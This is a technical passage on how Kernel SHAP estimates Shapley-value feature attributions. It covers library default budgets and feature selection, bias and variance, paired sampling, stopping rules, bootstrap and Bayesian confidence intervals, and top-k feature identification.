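|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33% | all |
| 2 | 210 | 18% | all |
| 3 | 910 | 13% | about 250 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 10% | about 205 |
| 5 | 6,006 | 9% | about 180 |
| 6 | 10,010 | 9% | about 165 |
| 7 | 12,870 | 8% | about 160 |

The remaining budget of 960 would have covered all 910 coalitions in layer 3, so it was the weight test that stopped the library. The numbers fit a simple reading of that test: enumerate a layer only if random draws would reach each of its coalitions at least once on average. After layer 1, random sampling would have spent about 310 draws on the 210 coalitions in layer 2, so enumerating them saves effort. Layer 3 would get only about 250 draws for 910 coalitions. Enumerating it would leave 50 evaluations for the four layers above, which hold more than a third of the total weight. (Kelodjou and colleagues accept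 that trade in their stable variant, which drops the weight test.)

The enumerated layers contain less than 1% of the proper coalitions but 51% of the weight, and they are the same in every run. The randomness in the estimate comes from the other 49% of the weight, which the library represents with a sample of about 3% of the coalitions in layers 3 to 7. Raising the budget helps more slowly than one might expect because, by the reading above, layer 3 is still sampled at random until the budget reaches about 3,740.

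### The default budget

If the user doesn't choose a budget, the SHAP documentation gives it as $2d + 2{,}048$ for $d$ features. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature while the default budget grows by two, so the share it covers falls quickly:

| Features | Proper coalitions | Default budget | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% |
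| 15 | 32,766 | 2,078 | 6% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 2,108 | 0.0002% |

With its default budget, the library can evaluate every coalition for up to 11 features, which leaves no coalition-sampling error. Experimenters therefore can't study this error on datasets with so few features at that budget, even with repeated runs.

The documentation describes the budget as the number of times the explainer re-evaluates the model, which leaves out the background rows. With 100 background rows, a default explanation of a 15-feature model takes 207,800 model runs, so users with slow models have a reason to lower the budget. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, which documents a wrapper around the shap library, shows how to cut it to 500 and advises users to check how much the values vary before deploying such a setting.

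Defaults vary between implementations. The version from RAPIDS, a collection of data science libraries for graphics processors, uses the same budget as shap. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to 8 features and combines exact calculation with repeated paired sampling for more. Captum's *KernelShap*, for neural networks written in PyTorch, takes 25 samples by default. With 25 coalitions and one constraint, the regression has no unique solution for more than 26 features, and an image explanation can easily have more segments than that. Captum also replaces the infinite weights with a weight of one million, so its attributions satisfy the sum constraint closely but not exactly. A paper that says it used Kernel SHAP with default settings might therefore have used 25 coalitions or more than 2,000, depending on the library.

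### Feature selection adds its own error

By default, the shap library selects a limited number of features before it fits the final regression, and gives all the others an attribution of exactly zero. The setting is called `l1_reg`, after the L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the coefficients to the quantity that the regression minimizes. A regression with this penalty, known as the lasso, pushes weak coefficients to zero. The library's documentation describes the procedure as a debiased lasso. It uses the penalty to choose the features, then refits them without it so that the penalty doesn't shrink their attributions.

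In the running example, suppose the library has evaluated all six proper coalitions but may keep only two features, and it keeps features 1 and 2. With $\beta_3$ fixed at zero, the coalitions pull the other two coefficients towards 19 and 9, as before. These already sum to 28, so the result is (19, 9, 0). The regression has split feature 3's value of 4 equally between the other two features. This result has no sampling error, so a larger budget could not improve it.

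The current documentation gives the default as `num_features(10)`, which keeps the top ten features. Until version 0.47.0, the default was "auto", which selected features only if the budget covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions. It chose how many to keep with the Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of coefficients. The default budget covers about 25% of coalitions for 13 features and 13% for 14, so "auto" selected features only in models with at least 14, while the new default does so in any model with more than ten.

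With 11 features, the default budget is large enough to compute every Shapley value exactly, but according to the documentation, the other default then keeps only ten of them. With 30 features, at least 20 attributions are zero whatever the model does, so a zero often does not mean that the model ignores the feature.

Upgrading the library can therefore change an explanation even if the model, input, background data and budget stay the same. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 but don't list the new default among its changes. Seldon's documentation still describes the old rule. Anyone comparing published Kernel SHAP results from before and after that release needs to know which setting each used.

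Kelodjou and colleagues point out that selection keeps explanations short enough to interpret. It can also reduce noise if most features contribute nothing, and it can make the regression solvable when the sample has fewer coalitions than the model has features. But it makes the result more sensitive to the sample in one respect, because a feature close to the cutoff may make the top ten in one run and miss it in the next. Its attribution then drops to zero, and the attributions of the other selected features change to make up the difference.

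An analyst estimating the Shapley values themselves should switch selection off, which Seldon lists `0` and `False` as the settings for. The regression then meets the condition in Lundberg and Lee's theorem again, and sampling is the only remaining source of error with respect to coalitions.

### The random seed

A fixed random seed makes repeated runs agree, and the RAPIDS version has an explicit `random_state` argument for setting one.

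It is less clear whether the shap library's Kernel SHAP explainer uses a seed. Its documentation lists a `seed` parameter "for reproducibility", but the function signature names only the model, the background data, the feature names and the link function (an optional transformation of the output). The signature also accepts any further arguments, without specifying how they are used. The documentation also lists `masker` and `algorithm`, which are missing from the signature too, so the text appears to come from a more general explainer class. The explainer may therefore accept a seed and ignore it.

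The easiest way to check whether the seed has any effect is to explain the same input twice with the same seed and compare the results. The model needs at least 12 features that vary between the input and the background data. With fewer, the default budget covers every coalition, so the two runs will agree even if the seed has no effect.

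## Bias, variance and convergence of the Kernel SHAP estimate

The sampling error of Kernel SHAP is harder to work out than that of permutation sampling, because Kernel SHAP solves a regression in which the random sample affects the answer in two places. Permutation sampling averages independent draws, so it has a textbook standard error.

Most of the theory analyzes a version of Kernel SHAP that draws every coalition independently, with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. The shap library instead enumerates the smallest and largest coalitions first, so the formulas for random draws describe its errors only roughly.

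### Consistent, but hard to analyse

The closed-form estimate depends on the sample through the matrix $\hat{A}$, which records how often features appear together, and the vector $\hat{b}$, which collects the coalition values. Let $A$ and $b$ be their averages over all proper coalitions, weighted by the Shapley kernel. As the sample grows, $\hat{A}$ approaches $A$ and $\hat{b}$ approaches $b$, so the estimate approaches the exact Shapley values. Covert and Lee show that this property, called consistency, holds for Kernel SHAP with any value function whose values are bounded.

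Consistency only describes what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity. With a finite budget, we also want to know the estimate's average and spread, which the inverse of $\hat{A}$ makes hard to work out. Suppose a sampled share with a true value of 0.5 comes out as 0.4 in one run and 0.6 in another. The shares average 0.5, but their inverses, 2.5 and 1.67, average 2.08 instead of 2. Inverting a random matrix has a similar effect. The same coalitions also determine $\hat{b}$, so its errors are related to those in $\hat{A}$ and we can't average the two quantities separately.

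### A version with the exact matrix

Half of this difficulty is avoidable, because $A$ does not depend on the model. Its diagonal entries are always 1/2, since the kernel gives every coalition the same weight as its complement. Its other entries all equal a single number that depends only on $d$. Covert and Lee therefore proposed computing $A$ exactly and estimating only $b$, with

$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\,v(z_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\mathbf{0})\,\mathbf{1}$$

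Because $A$ has such a regular structure, the estimate simplifies to

$$\bar{\beta}_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{d} + c_d\Bigl(\bar{b}_i - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bar{b}_j\Bigr), \qquad c_d = 2\Bigl(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{d-1}\Bigr)$$

The estimate for each feature is an equal share of the total plus a constant times the difference between its entry in $\bar{b}$ and the average entry. In the running example, $v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2 + 12z_1z_2z_3$, the constant $c_3$ is 3 and the exact $b$ is (6, 2.67, 1.67). Feature 1 therefore gets 9.33 + 3 × (6 − 3.44) = 17, which is its exact Shapley value.

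The estimate is a linear function of $\bar{b}$, and $\bar{b}$ is correct on average, so this version is unbiased. Its variance falls exactly in proportion to $1/n$. Covert and Lee call it unbiased KernelSHAP.

The unbiased version can be very noisy, however. In the example, a single draw of the coalition {1,2} gives (25.3, 25.3, −22.7). If a model is purely additive, so that each feature contributes a fixed amount, ordinary Kernel SHAP is exact once the regression has a unique solution, but the unbiased version still varies from run to run.

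### Measured bias and variance

An estimator's average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\beta}-\phi\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\beta}-\mathbb{E}\hat{\beta}\|^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\hat{\beta}-\phi\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

The variance measures how far individual runs are from the average run, and the squared bias measures how far the average run is from the target. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census income model 250 times with each version of Kernel SHAP. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both versions, and the ordinary version had much lower variance.

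They then repeated the measurement for 100 predictions on each of three datasets, with 256 samples per explanation and 100 runs:

| Squared bias / variance | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased version | 0.0002 / 0.0208 | 0.0001 / 0.0125 | 0.0026 / 0.2561 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.0000 / 0.0007 | 0.0000 / 0.0006 | 0.0000 / 0.0002 |

The provably unbiased version appears to have the larger bias because the experiment used a finite number of runs. The average of 100 runs has a hundredth of the variance of one run, and 0.2561 divided by 100 rounds to 0.0026, the "bias" in the table. The experiment therefore can't detect a squared bias much smaller than 1% of the variance, and rounding to four decimals reduces the precision further. The results are still precise enough for the practical conclusion. Covert and Lee recommend the ordinary version because its variance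 is 20 to 1,000 times lower, which matters much more than a bias this small.

### Why the ordinary version usually varies less

A later analysis explains the gap. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that many Shapley estimators share the same form of leading error. For Kernel SHAP with random draws, it works out as

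$$\hat{\beta}_i - \phi_i \approx \frac{c_d}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl(z_{k,i}-\frac{|S_k|}{d}\Bigr)\,e(S_k)$$

where $e(S) = v(S) - u(S)$ is the residual from the regression on all coalitions. The bracket is positive if feature $i$ is in the coalition and negative if it is not. With every coalition in the regression, these terms cancel, which is why large residuals in the running example did no harm to the exact answer. A random sample cancels them only partly, so large residuals mean large sampling error.

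The unbiased version has the same kind of leading error, but with the raw value $v(S)$ in place of the residual, minus the average. Raw values are often much larger than residuals, because a linear function explains much of what most models do.

This isn't guaranteed, though. In the running example, the residuals are between −4 and −11, while half of the raw values are zero. The variances of the three attributions sum to 420 per draw for Kernel SHAP and 363 for the unbiased version, so the unbiased version is slightly better here. Adding 100 to every model output leaves the Shapley values and Kernel SHAP's variance unchanged, but it raises the unbiased version's variance to about 67,600, because $\bar{b}$ multiplies the random coalition by the whole output, including the added constant. A model whose average prediction is far from zero already has such a constant in its outputs. Subtracting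 $v(\varnothing)$ from every value first would remove it with negligible extra computation.

Kernel SHAP's bias is small because the leading error averages zero. Any bias must come from the remainder that the approximation leaves out. Liu and colleagues bound the average squared remainder by a term that falls as $1/n^2$ plus another that shrinks exponentially. Quadrupling the number of samples cuts the variance to a quarter and the main term of the bound on the squared bias to a sixteenth. Their proof covers a version of the regression with a small ridge penalty on the squared coefficients, which ensures a unique solution.

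### The asymptotic distribution

Covert and Lee could not prove how fast Kernel SHAP's variance falls. They multiplied the measured variance by the number of samples, found that the product stayed roughly constant, and took this as evidence for a rate of $1/n$. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it. For large samples the estimate follows a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat{\beta}-\phi) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{N}(0,\; J^{-1} I J^{-1})$$

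They replace the last coefficient with the required total minus the others, so each coalition enters the regression as a vector $x$ of length $d-1$ with entries $x_i = z_i - z_d$. The two matrices are then

$$J = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}[e(S)^2\, x x^{\top}]$$

$J$ depends only on how the method draws coalitions, while $I$ also depends on the model through the squared residuals. The result assumes that $v$ is not additive, since for an additive $v$ the residuals are all zero and there is no estimation error.

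For the running example, the formula gives per-draw variances of 155, 155 and 110 for the three features. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 for feature 1 would take 155/0.5² = 620 random coalitions.

Analysts can estimate both matrices from the coalitions they have already evaluated. Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a simulated value function with four features, $v = e^{\beta^{\top} z} - 1$, using 1,000 repetitions at sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The predicted standard deviations matched the observed ones even at 256 samples. The test is lenient because four features have only 14 proper coalitions, so 256 draws reach each of them about 18 times on average. With 30 features, 256 draws could reach only a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion coalitions.

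### Is the estimate strictly unbiased?

Mayer and Wüthrich also answer the question Covert and Lee had left open by showing that the Kernel SHAP estimator is not unbiased. At any sample size, there is some chance that the sampled coalitions do not determine a unique solution, for instance because every draw is the same coalition. The estimate is then undefined, so the estimator has no defined average and cannot be unbiased.

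The objection is correct but has little bearing on accuracy. In the running example, the regression lacks a unique solution only if every draw comes from the same coalition and its complement, such as {1} and {2,3}. The chance of this is 1 in 3 with two draws and about 1 in 20,000 with ten. If we exclude those samples, the remaining estimates average exactly to the Shapley values, 17, 7 and 4. For example, with two draws from different complementary pairs, the average estimate is (19, 9, 0), (19, 3, 6) or (13, 9, 6), depending on which of the three pairs is missing. These cases are equally likely, so the overall average is (17, 7, 4). This exact balance relies on the symmetry of three features. In larger models the estimate can be biased, but only by the small amount that the remainder allows.

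### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates the complement of every coalition that Kernel SHAP draws. With three features, for example, if Kernel SHAP draws {1}, it also evaluates {2,3}. This is the counterpart of reversing an ordering in permutation sampling. Covert and Lee proposed it to reduce the variance of both of their estimators.

They proved their main result for the unbiased version. Let $\bar{\beta}_{2n}$ be the estimate from $2n$ independent coalitions and $\check{\beta}_n$ the estimate from $n$ pairs, so that both use the same number of evaluations. Then

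$$\text{Cov}(\bar{\beta}_{2n}) - \text{Cov}(\check{\beta}_n) = \frac{1}{2n}\,C\,G_v\,C^{\top}, \qquad G_v = -\text{Cov}\bigl(Z v(Z),\,(\mathbf{1}-Z)\,v(\mathbf{1}-Z)\bigr)$$

where $Z$ is a random coalition written as zeros and ones, and $C$ is a fixed matrix that turns errors in $b$ into errors in the attributions. If $G_v$ is positive semidefinite (if it has no negative eigenvalues), pairing cannot increase the variance of any attribution, or of any weighted sum of attributions.

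Some value functions violate this condition, but all of them satisfy the weaker condition that no diagonal entry of $G_v$ is negative. This is because a feature never belongs to both a coalition and its complement, so one of the two terms in its covariance is always zero, leaving the square of the average of $Z_i v(Z)$.

Covert and Lee interpret the weaker condition as meaning that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley value estimate. That does not follow, because the diagonal of $G_v$ describes the entries of $b$, and every attribution combines several of them. Take a model with three features and $v = 10z_1 - 10z_2$. For feature 1, the unbiased version returns 20 from either {1} or {2,3}, 10 from either {2} or {1,3}, and 0 from either {3} or {1,2}. Every coalition gives the same answer as its complement, so the second evaluation is wasted and pairing doubles the variance at a given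 budget. (Ordinary Kernel SHAP gets this model exactly right, because it is additive.)

For the ordinary version, Mayer and Wüthrich supplied the missing proof. A coalition and its complement together act like a single data point, whose residual is half the difference between the two original residuals:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[e(S) - e(\bar{S})\bigr]$$

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so pairing never increases the average squared residual. In the running example, {1} has a residual of −7 and {2,3} has one of −11, so half their difference is 2. The other two pairs also give 2. The summed variance is 24 per pair, compared with 210 for two independent draws.

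This proof compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, though, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. At an equal number of evaluations, pairing helps when complementary coalitions tend to have residuals of the same sign. The residuals have opposite signs in a model from the section on permutation sampling, where any one or two features are worth 12 and all three are worth 24. Each Shapley value is 8, so the residual is +4 for every single feature and −4 for every pair of features. Half the difference between complementary residuals is still 4 in size, so the second evaluation does not help.

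Paired Kernel SHAP works best when features interact at most two at a time, because two-way interactions leave identical residuals in a coalition and its complement. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the method is then exact once it has $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements, which makes 58 proper coalitions for 30 features. One ordering of the features and its reverse provide 58 coalitions that meet this condition, because the coalitions along the reversed ordering are the complements of those along the original.

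### How much pairing saves in practice

Covert and Lee compared how many samples four estimators need to reach the same average squared error. They explained 100 predictions from each of four models: boosted trees for the census, bank and credit data, and a logistic regression on 100 genes for classifying breast cancers. The counts are relative to the best estimator on each dataset:

| | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
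|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Kernel SHAP | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without pairing, Kernel SHAP needed about nine times as many samples on average. Pairing helped the unbiased version most on the German credit data, where it cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 41. One likely reason is that a constant in the model's output cancels between a coalition and its complement.

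Covert and Lee extrapolated these numbers from the variance over 100 runs of 2,048 samples, assuming that the error is all variance and falls as $1/n$, which their other experiments support. Their pseudocode counts a pair as one sample, and they don't say whether the comparison corrects for the second evaluation. If it doesn't, the average saving in model evaluations is a factor of about 4.5, and only 1.2 on the breast cancer data.

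*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shap library's implementation already includes paired sampling. Users of the library should therefore not expect a further ninefold gain from adding pairs.

### Deciding when to stop

A fixed budget ignores how difficult a particular prediction is to explain. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation among the attributions is a small enough fraction $t$ of their range:

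$$\frac{\max_i \hat{\sigma}_i}{\max_i \hat{\beta}_i - \min_i \hat{\beta}_i} < t$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is the estimated standard deviation of attribution $i$ at the current sample size. In the running example, the attributions range from 4 to 17, so a threshold of 1% requires every standard deviation to be below 0.13. With the variances given earlier, meeting this threshold would take about 9,200 draws with random coalitions or 473 pairs with paired sampling.

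Because standard deviations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the current ratio also gives a forecast. If the ratio is $r$ after $n$ samples, reaching $t$ will take about

$$\hat{N} = n\left(\frac{r}{t}\right)^2$$

samples in total. Suppose the ratio is 4% after 1,000 samples and the analyst wants 1%. The ratio has to fall to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many samples, or 16,000. She can then decide whether the extra 15,000 are worth the computing time, or settle for 2%, which would take only 4,000.

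For the unbiased version, the software can calculate the standard deviations directly from the sampled values. For ordinary Kernel SHAP, Covert and Lee divide the $n$ sampled coalitions into batches of $m$, compute a separate estimate from each batch, and multiply the covariance of these estimates by $m/n$. If ten batches of 100 coalitions give estimates for one feature with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the estimate from all 1,000 coalitions is about $2\sqrt{100/1000} \approx 0.63$. This adds almost no computing time because the method has to evaluate these coalitions anyway.

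Ten batches give only a rough estimate, typically off by about a quarter. Each batch must also be large enough for the regression to have a unique solution. Estimating the matrices $I$ and $J$ from the whole sample avoids both problems but relies on the normal approximation.

Covert and Lee compared forecasts of the number of samples needed with the number actually needed on the census data, at a threshold of 0.5%. The early forecasts were too high on average but became more accurate as samples accumulated. An early forecast may therefore lead an analyst to give up too soon.

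The rule can be satisfied while small attributions are still imprecise, because it compares every standard deviation with the full range. At a threshold of 1%, a feature whose attribution is 1% of the range can have a standard deviation as large as the attribution. The rule also fails if all the exact values are equal, as in the model where each feature is worth 8. The range of the estimates then comes entirely from sampling error and shrinks as fast as the standard deviations do, so the ratio never settles below a small threshold.

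Covert and Lee extended the same approach to explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Two such methods are SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance among its features, and Shapley Effects, which divides the variation in its output. Evaluating a single coalition normally requires averaging over many rows of data. Covert and Lee's estimator instead draws one random row for each sampled coalition, and the regression averages out the extra noise. It still converges to the correct values, and it did so much faster on the bank and breast cancer data, where the versions that averaged over rows first were too slow to run to convergence.

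### Comparison with permutation sampling

In the running example, a pair of coalitions happens to give every attribution the same variance as a pair of orderings, 8. But a pair of orderings passes through four proper coalitions and a pair of coalitions contains only two, so paired Kernel SHAP reaches the same accuracy with half the evaluations.

Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired Kernel SHAP with paired permutation sampling for larger games. For the four-feature function described earlier, they found the two methods about equally good per sample, with total variances of 0.00151 for Kernel SHAP and 0.00165 for permutation sampling. But the Kernel SHAP total covers only the three coefficients that the regression fits. Adding the variance of the fourth, which the constraint determines, raises the total to about 0.0022, so permutation sampling is somewhat better per sample.

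With ten features, permutation sampling was clearly better per sample than Kernel SHAP. The model was the exponential of a weighted sum of the features, with weights drawn once at random. Kernel SHAP's estimate for the first feature had a significantly larger standard deviation than permutation sampling's.

But each sample in permutation sampling requires more evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich count $2d$ evaluations for an ordering and its reverse, or 20 with ten features, compared with two for a pair of coalitions in Kernel SHAP. When they multiplied each method's variance by its evaluations per sample, Kernel SHAP had the lower result. With four features, the same adjustment gives Kernel SHAP about a third of the variance of permutation sampling.

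The ranking therefore depends on what the analyst counts. Counting model evaluations is usually right, because running the model takes most of the time. However, two simulated functions of the same exponential form are weak evidence for a general ranking. Permutation sampling also has the additive recovery property, which gives non-interacting groups of features their correct totals. In the earlier five-feature example, paired Kernel SHAP with 100 samples gave −0.8593 for the first feature, whose exact value is −0.8153. Five features have only 15 complementary pairs, so nearly all of them would have appeared among the 100 draws. The error remained because random draws don't reproduce the kernel's weights exactly.

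### Guarantees for a finite sample

An asymptotic formula holds in the limit and does not specify how large a sample has to be. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved what they believe to be the first guarantee for Kernel SHAP at a finite sample size. With probability above $1-\delta$, the distance $\|\hat{\beta}-\phi\|$ between the estimated and exact attributions is less than $\varepsilon$ if the number of sampled coalitions is at least of order

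$$\frac{d\log d \cdot R}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2} + d\log d\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $R$ is the sum of the squared residuals over all proper coalitions, weighted by the Shapley kernel.

The first term is the number of coalitions needed to average out the residuals, and it is zero for an additive model. The second is the number needed for the sampled matrix to approximate the exact one well, and it doesn't depend on the model. The bound for the unbiased version contains the values themselves instead of the residuals, which is consistent with its higher variance in experiments.

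The required sample grows slowly with the number of features, as long as $R$ does not increase much. Going from 10 features to 20 multiplies the number of coalitions by 1,024 but $d \log d$ by only 2.6.

The theorem holds for any value function and any way of filling in absent features. It assumes that the software computes each coalition's value exactly for the chosen target, so it doesn't account for error from using too few background rows. It covers drawing coalitions independently with replacement, and deciding at random, separately for each coalition, whether to include it. It doesn't cover pairing, which Chen, Seshadri and colleagues tested only in experiments. It also assumes a regression without feature selection, so it gives no guarantee for the shap library's default of keeping ten features.

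The bound is also of limited use for choosing a budget, because it leaves out a constant factor and calculating $R$ exactly would require evaluating every coalition. It is pessimistic at high confidence levels too. Because $\delta$ is in the denominator of the first term, moving from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies that term by ten. Under the normal approximation, the same change for a single attribute takes only about 2.5 times as many samples.

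The normal approximation and the variance formula are therefore more practical tools, if the sample is large enough for them to hold. Liu and colleagues show that a sample of order $d\log^4 d$ is enough for the leading error to dominate in Kernel SHAP. They assume that the model's outputs are bounded and that the leading variance, summed over all features, grows in proportion to $d$. For 30 features, $d\log^4 d$ is about 4,000, roughly twice the shap library's default budget of 2,108. This result also omits a constant, so it doesn't establish whether the default is large enough.

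## Confidence intervals and the reliability of feature rankings

People often read a Shapley value explanation as a ranking. For example, a lender that has to tell a rejected applicant the four main reasons for the decision needs to know which four features rank highest more than it needs precise attributions. But the ranking can be wrong even when every attribution is nearly right, because the difference between two attributions may be smaller than the error in estimating it.

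### How often two features swap

Suppose the exact value of feature $i$ is larger than that of feature $j$ by $\Delta$. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimates come out in the wrong order with probability

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\text{SD}(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02 each, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.028. A gap of 0.01 then swaps 36% of the time and a gap of 0.05 about 4% of the time. Even 4% adds up in a long ranking. Ten features spaced 0.05 apart form nine neighbouring pairs, so on average about one pair swaps in every three runs.

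The errors are usually not independent, however, and the variance of the difference depends on their covariance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\phi_i, \hat\phi_j)$$

The attributions must sum to a fixed total, so if one is too high, others must be too low. This makes the covariances negative on average, which makes swaps more likely. With two features, the errors are exact opposites, and the chance of a swap at a gap of 0.05 rises from 4% to 11%. With $d$ features of equal variance, the average correlation is $-1/(d-1)$, which is only −0.03 for 30 features, although particular pairs can be far from the average.

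In the running example, $v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2 + 12z_1z_2z_3$, features 2 and 3 have exact values of 7 and 4. With 100 random coalitions, Kernel SHAP's estimates for them have variances of about 1.55 and 1.10 and a covariance of −0.55. The estimates rank the two features in the wrong order about 6% of the time, but a calculation that ignored the covariance would give 3%. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) derives a test for the difference between two Shapley values that includes the covariance. The test is for a different problem, dividing a regression's $R^2$ among its variables, where the uncertainty comes from the limited number of observations.

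### Bootstrapping the sampled coalitions

To use the swap formula, an analyst needs standard deviations and covariances from a single run. Covert and Lee's method estimates them by splitting the sample into batches. The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the coalitions already evaluated, and refits the regression. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the sampling error. This takes no further model runs. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) used the bootstrap, with 250 samples per explanation, because their earlier work had found it considerably more stable than Covert and Lee's estimate.

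The ordinary bootstrap assumes that the original coalitions were drawn independently. If the software never draws the same coalition twice, the bootstrap can overstate the error. In the running example, evaluating all six proper coalitions gives the exact values, so the sampling error is zero. But a bootstrap sample might contain {1} and {2,3} twice each, {3} and {1,2} once each, and the other two not at all, which gives estimates of (19, 3, 6). Because the estimates vary between bootstrap samples, the estimated error would be greater than zero.

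Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes a correction called the Symmetric bootstrap. His version of Kernel SHAP groups coalitions by size, decides from the kernel weights how many to draw from each group, and draws them without replacement, together with their complements. Suppose it has evaluated $n$ of the $N$ coalitions in a group. In each bootstrap sample, an evaluated coalition then appears zero, one or two times, with probabilities

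$$P(0) = P(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{n}{N}\right), \qquad P(1) = \tfrac{n}{N}$$

When 20 of a group's 40 coalitions are evaluated, each bootstrap sample leaves out five, includes five twice and includes ten once. If all 40 are evaluated, each appears exactly once in every bootstrap sample, and the group adds no variance. The shap library evaluates all of the smallest and largest coalitions, so a bootstrap of its output should resample only the coalitions of intermediate size.

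Aanes tested the Symmetric bootstrap on life expectancy data by running the estimator 300 times and comparing the actual spread of the results with the bootstrap estimates. With 16 features and 400 sampled coalitions, the estimates were close to the actual spread, while the bootstrap built into the R package shapr gave standard deviations that were too small for most features. With 5 features and 14 coalitions, the Symmetric bootstrap's standard deviations were somewhat too low and shapr's were somewhat too high. The Doubled half bootstrap, an existing alternative for sampling without replacement, matched the Symmetric bootstrap in the larger test but did poorly in the smaller one, where on average 50 of its 300 bootstrap samples had no unique solution. Both tests used the same dataset and a linear model, and Aanes did not measure how often intervals built from these standard deviations contain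 the exact values.

### Credible intervals from BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, take a Bayesian approach. Their method, BayesSHAP, uses the same coalitions and kernel weights as Kernel SHAP but treats whatever the linear function fails to fit as random noise. With $v(\varnothing)$ set to zero, the model is

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i + \varepsilon_S, \qquad \varepsilon_S \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(S)}\right)$$

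The prior for the attributions is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the prior for $\sigma^2$ is nearly uninformative. Combining these priors with the sampled values gives a probability distribution for each attribution. The distribution is centred on the solution of the weighted regression with a ridge penalty, whose effect shrinks as the sample grows. If the assumptions hold, a 95% credible interval contains the attribution with 95% probability.

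Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the estimates from 10,000 samples, which should have been 95% of the time. For BayesSHAP, the share ranged from 87.9% to 98.4% across 13 sets of inputs. The two tabular datasets were among the worst, with 87.9% for criminal records (COMPAS) and 89.6% for German credit, so their intervals missed more than twice as often as they should have. The 10,000-sample estimates came from the same kind of regression, so this test couldn't detect an error that persists in large samples.

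One possible reason for the uneven coverage is that the residuals are not noise, and their size can depend on which features are in the coalition. In the running example, assuming noise of equal variance would give each attribution a variance of 140 per random draw, while the actual variances are 155, 155 and 110. Intervals based on 140 would contain the exact value about 94% of the time for features 1 and 2 and 97% for feature 3. Under the noise assumption, the intervals also keep a positive width even after the software has evaluated every coalition.

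BayesSHAP can also forecast how many more samples an explanation needs. After $M$ initial samples, the number still required for a 95% interval is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\mu}\,(W/1.96)^2} - M$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the fit, $\bar\mu$ is the average weight and $W$ is the desired width. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula sets it to 1.96 standard deviations, which is the distance from the centre to one end. As in Covert and Lee's forecast, the total number of samples grows with the inverse square of the desired width.

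They tested the forecast with their Bayesian version of LIME on images of the handwritten digit 4, and the interval widths were close to those requested. Even for the widest interval requested, the number of samples needed ranged from 200 to 5,000, depending on the image.

### Finding the top features

The lender from the start of this section does not need narrow intervals for every feature. If one feature is clearly ahead, measuring it more precisely can't change the list of top features. Kariyappa and colleagues designed SHAP@k for this case. The user chooses the number of features $k$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature returned should have an exact Shapley value no more than $\varepsilon$ below the true $k$-th largest. SHAP@k does not guarantee the order within the list.

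SHAP@k puts a confidence interval around each attribution and divides the features into the current top $k$ and the rest. Sampling stops when the highest upper limit among the rest exceeds the lowest lower limit in the top $k$ by no more than $\varepsilon$. Each interval has an error probability of $\delta/d$, so the chance that at least one of the $d$ intervals is wrong is at most $\delta$, even if their errors are correlated.

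When the software samples each feature separately, SHAP@k also saves work by drawing new samples only for the two features whose limits it is comparing. Kernel SHAP estimates all features together, so it can use only the stopping rule. Kariyappa and colleagues measured the savings on neural networks for four credit datasets, with $k = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The comparison methods sampled until every interval was narrower than $\varepsilon$:

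| Model evaluations | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC | UCI Credit |
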